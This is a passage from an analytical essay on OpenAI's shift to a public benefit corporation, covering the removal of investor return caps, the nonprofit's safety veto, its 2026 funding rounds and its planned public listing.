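OpenAI gave reasons for the change besides its investors' preferences. According to OpenAI (2024), the company estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. In May 2025 Altman told employees, in a letter published by OpenAI (2025), that serving everyone who wanted its products required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. On this view, if OpenAI kept its old terms and fell behind, it would do nothing for the mission, because less scrupulous companies would build AGI instead.

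Altman also wrote that the caps had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He didn't explain why, but presumably he thought a single winner could collect monopoly profits that ought to be shared, whereas competitors would drive each other's profits down. But if competition kept returns below the caps, the caps would cost investors very little. A better argument is that investors who can choose among several laboratories will prefer one that doesn't limit their returns.

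Investors could also want the caps removed for a practical reason, even if they never expected to reach them. Investors from different rounds had different caps, so their stakes weren't interchangeable and nobody could easily trade them on a stock exchange.

In its December 2024 post, OpenAI complained that the old structure didn't let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The nonprofit's directors could always consider investors' interests as a means of raising money. They couldn't treat those interests as a goal in themselves, but a mission-first rule is meant to prevent that, so OpenAI was objecting to the rule's intended effect.

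Altman's letter cited Anthropic and xAI to show that the PBC had become the standard form for AGI laboratories. (xAI had in fact already dropped its equivalent status.)

### When the mission's guardian can refuse

Charity law allows the nonprofit's directors to waive one of its rights only if they honestly think this serves the mission and they get fair value for it. But they can argue that a waiver serves the mission because OpenAI would have no influence over how AGI turns out without the investors' money. Delaware courts defer to charity directors on that kind of judgment, so the duty is more likely to raise the price of a waiver than to prevent one.

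The attorneys general could hold out for more because they didn't need the investors' money, and after their review the nonprofit kept the right to appoint directors and a veto on safety. A term is therefore harder to bargain away when someone outside the deal must also be satisfied. But that outsider may want something from the company too. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune what the state had secured, he included OpenAI's commitment to stay there. An official who wants to keep a large employer has some reason not to push it too hard, and the attorneys general did let OpenAI abolish the caps on investors' returns.

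Investors also accepted OpenAI's old terms for years, even though the agreement put the mission above their returns. Under those terms, OpenAI raised more than $100 million in its first round in 2019, then $1 billion from Microsoft that year and $10 billion more in 2023. Those sums may have been small compared with what OpenAI needed later, but it raised far more after the restructuring, while the nonprofit still appointed its directors. Its March 2026 round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

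Investors insisted on removing the caps on their profits but accepted the mission-only clause and the nonprofit's veto, which suggests that they care more about profit limits than about who controls safety. The boom in AI investment probably made them less demanding, and they may also have assumed that the nonprofit would rarely do anything expensive. They might bargain much harder over the veto if it ever cost them $10 billion.

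A company with plenty of money can refuse new terms. Anthropic raised a record sum from the public with its trust in place, so for now it is under little pressure to weaken the trust for the next investor. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). The $20 billion it was trying to raise in late 2026 would cover about four and a half months of such losses, although an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

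Suppose OpenAI's board made Decision A during that round, withholding the $10 billion model because it was dangerous. Investors would probably lose a lawsuit and couldn't choose new directors, but those who hadn't yet committed money could walk away or ask the nonprofit to give up its veto. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion of the $20 billion by December, which left about $9 billion uncommitted. The board would know this when it voted. The mission-only clause would let it consider the loss of funding only as a threat to the mission, but a frightened director would probably describe the loss that way anyway.

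### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a public offering. It had not decided when to go ahead and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that growing concern about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

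OpenAI turned to private investors instead. Some offered money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, when OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). At the end of October, the company cut its funding target from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Investors complained about OpenAI's spending and the opacity of its accounts, according to Landymore. None of these reports mentions a demand to change the nonprofit's powers.

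In early November, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Faisal reported that by December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027.

A listing would give OpenAI an occasion to change the nonprofit's rights, though it wouldn't end them by itself. Companies usually rewrite their certificates before going public, and many agreements with early investors end automatically when the shares start trading. The nonprofit would have to approve most changes that weakened its Class N stock. The Safety and Security Committee's position is less clear because its veto depends on an unpublished contract, so outsiders can't check whether a listing would end it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of rights will survive.

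The nonprofit should also negotiate any improvements it wants before the offering. American stock exchanges let a company list with unequal voting rights, but they generally forbid it to take votes away from public stockholders afterwards. For example, abolishing the other stockholders' power to dismiss up to a third of the board each year would be harder after the offering.

Going public could help the mission in other ways. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would cut the stake that stockholders need to sue over the directors' balancing of interests from about $25 billion to $2 million. Public buyers could also refuse to pay the offer price, but none of them could individually negotiate a condition like SoftBank's. Large funds and the banks selling the shares could still press for changes before the offering, and a falling share price would worry employees who own stock.

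A public market would also make it easier for the nonprofit to sell its ordinary shares, worth close to $200 billion in September 2026 by Not For Private Gain's estimate. Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that the nonprofit could sell them all and still control the board. Selling them might help the mission by making the nonprofit more like Anthropic's trust, with votes but little financial stake in the share price, although it would still have its warrant.

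Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to delay OpenAI's offering or attach conditions to it until the company fully discloses the risks of its governance. Even if the Commission refuses, OpenAI will have to disclose some information, because a company going public must file its certificate of incorporation and its most important contracts. Those may include the contract that gives the committee its veto.
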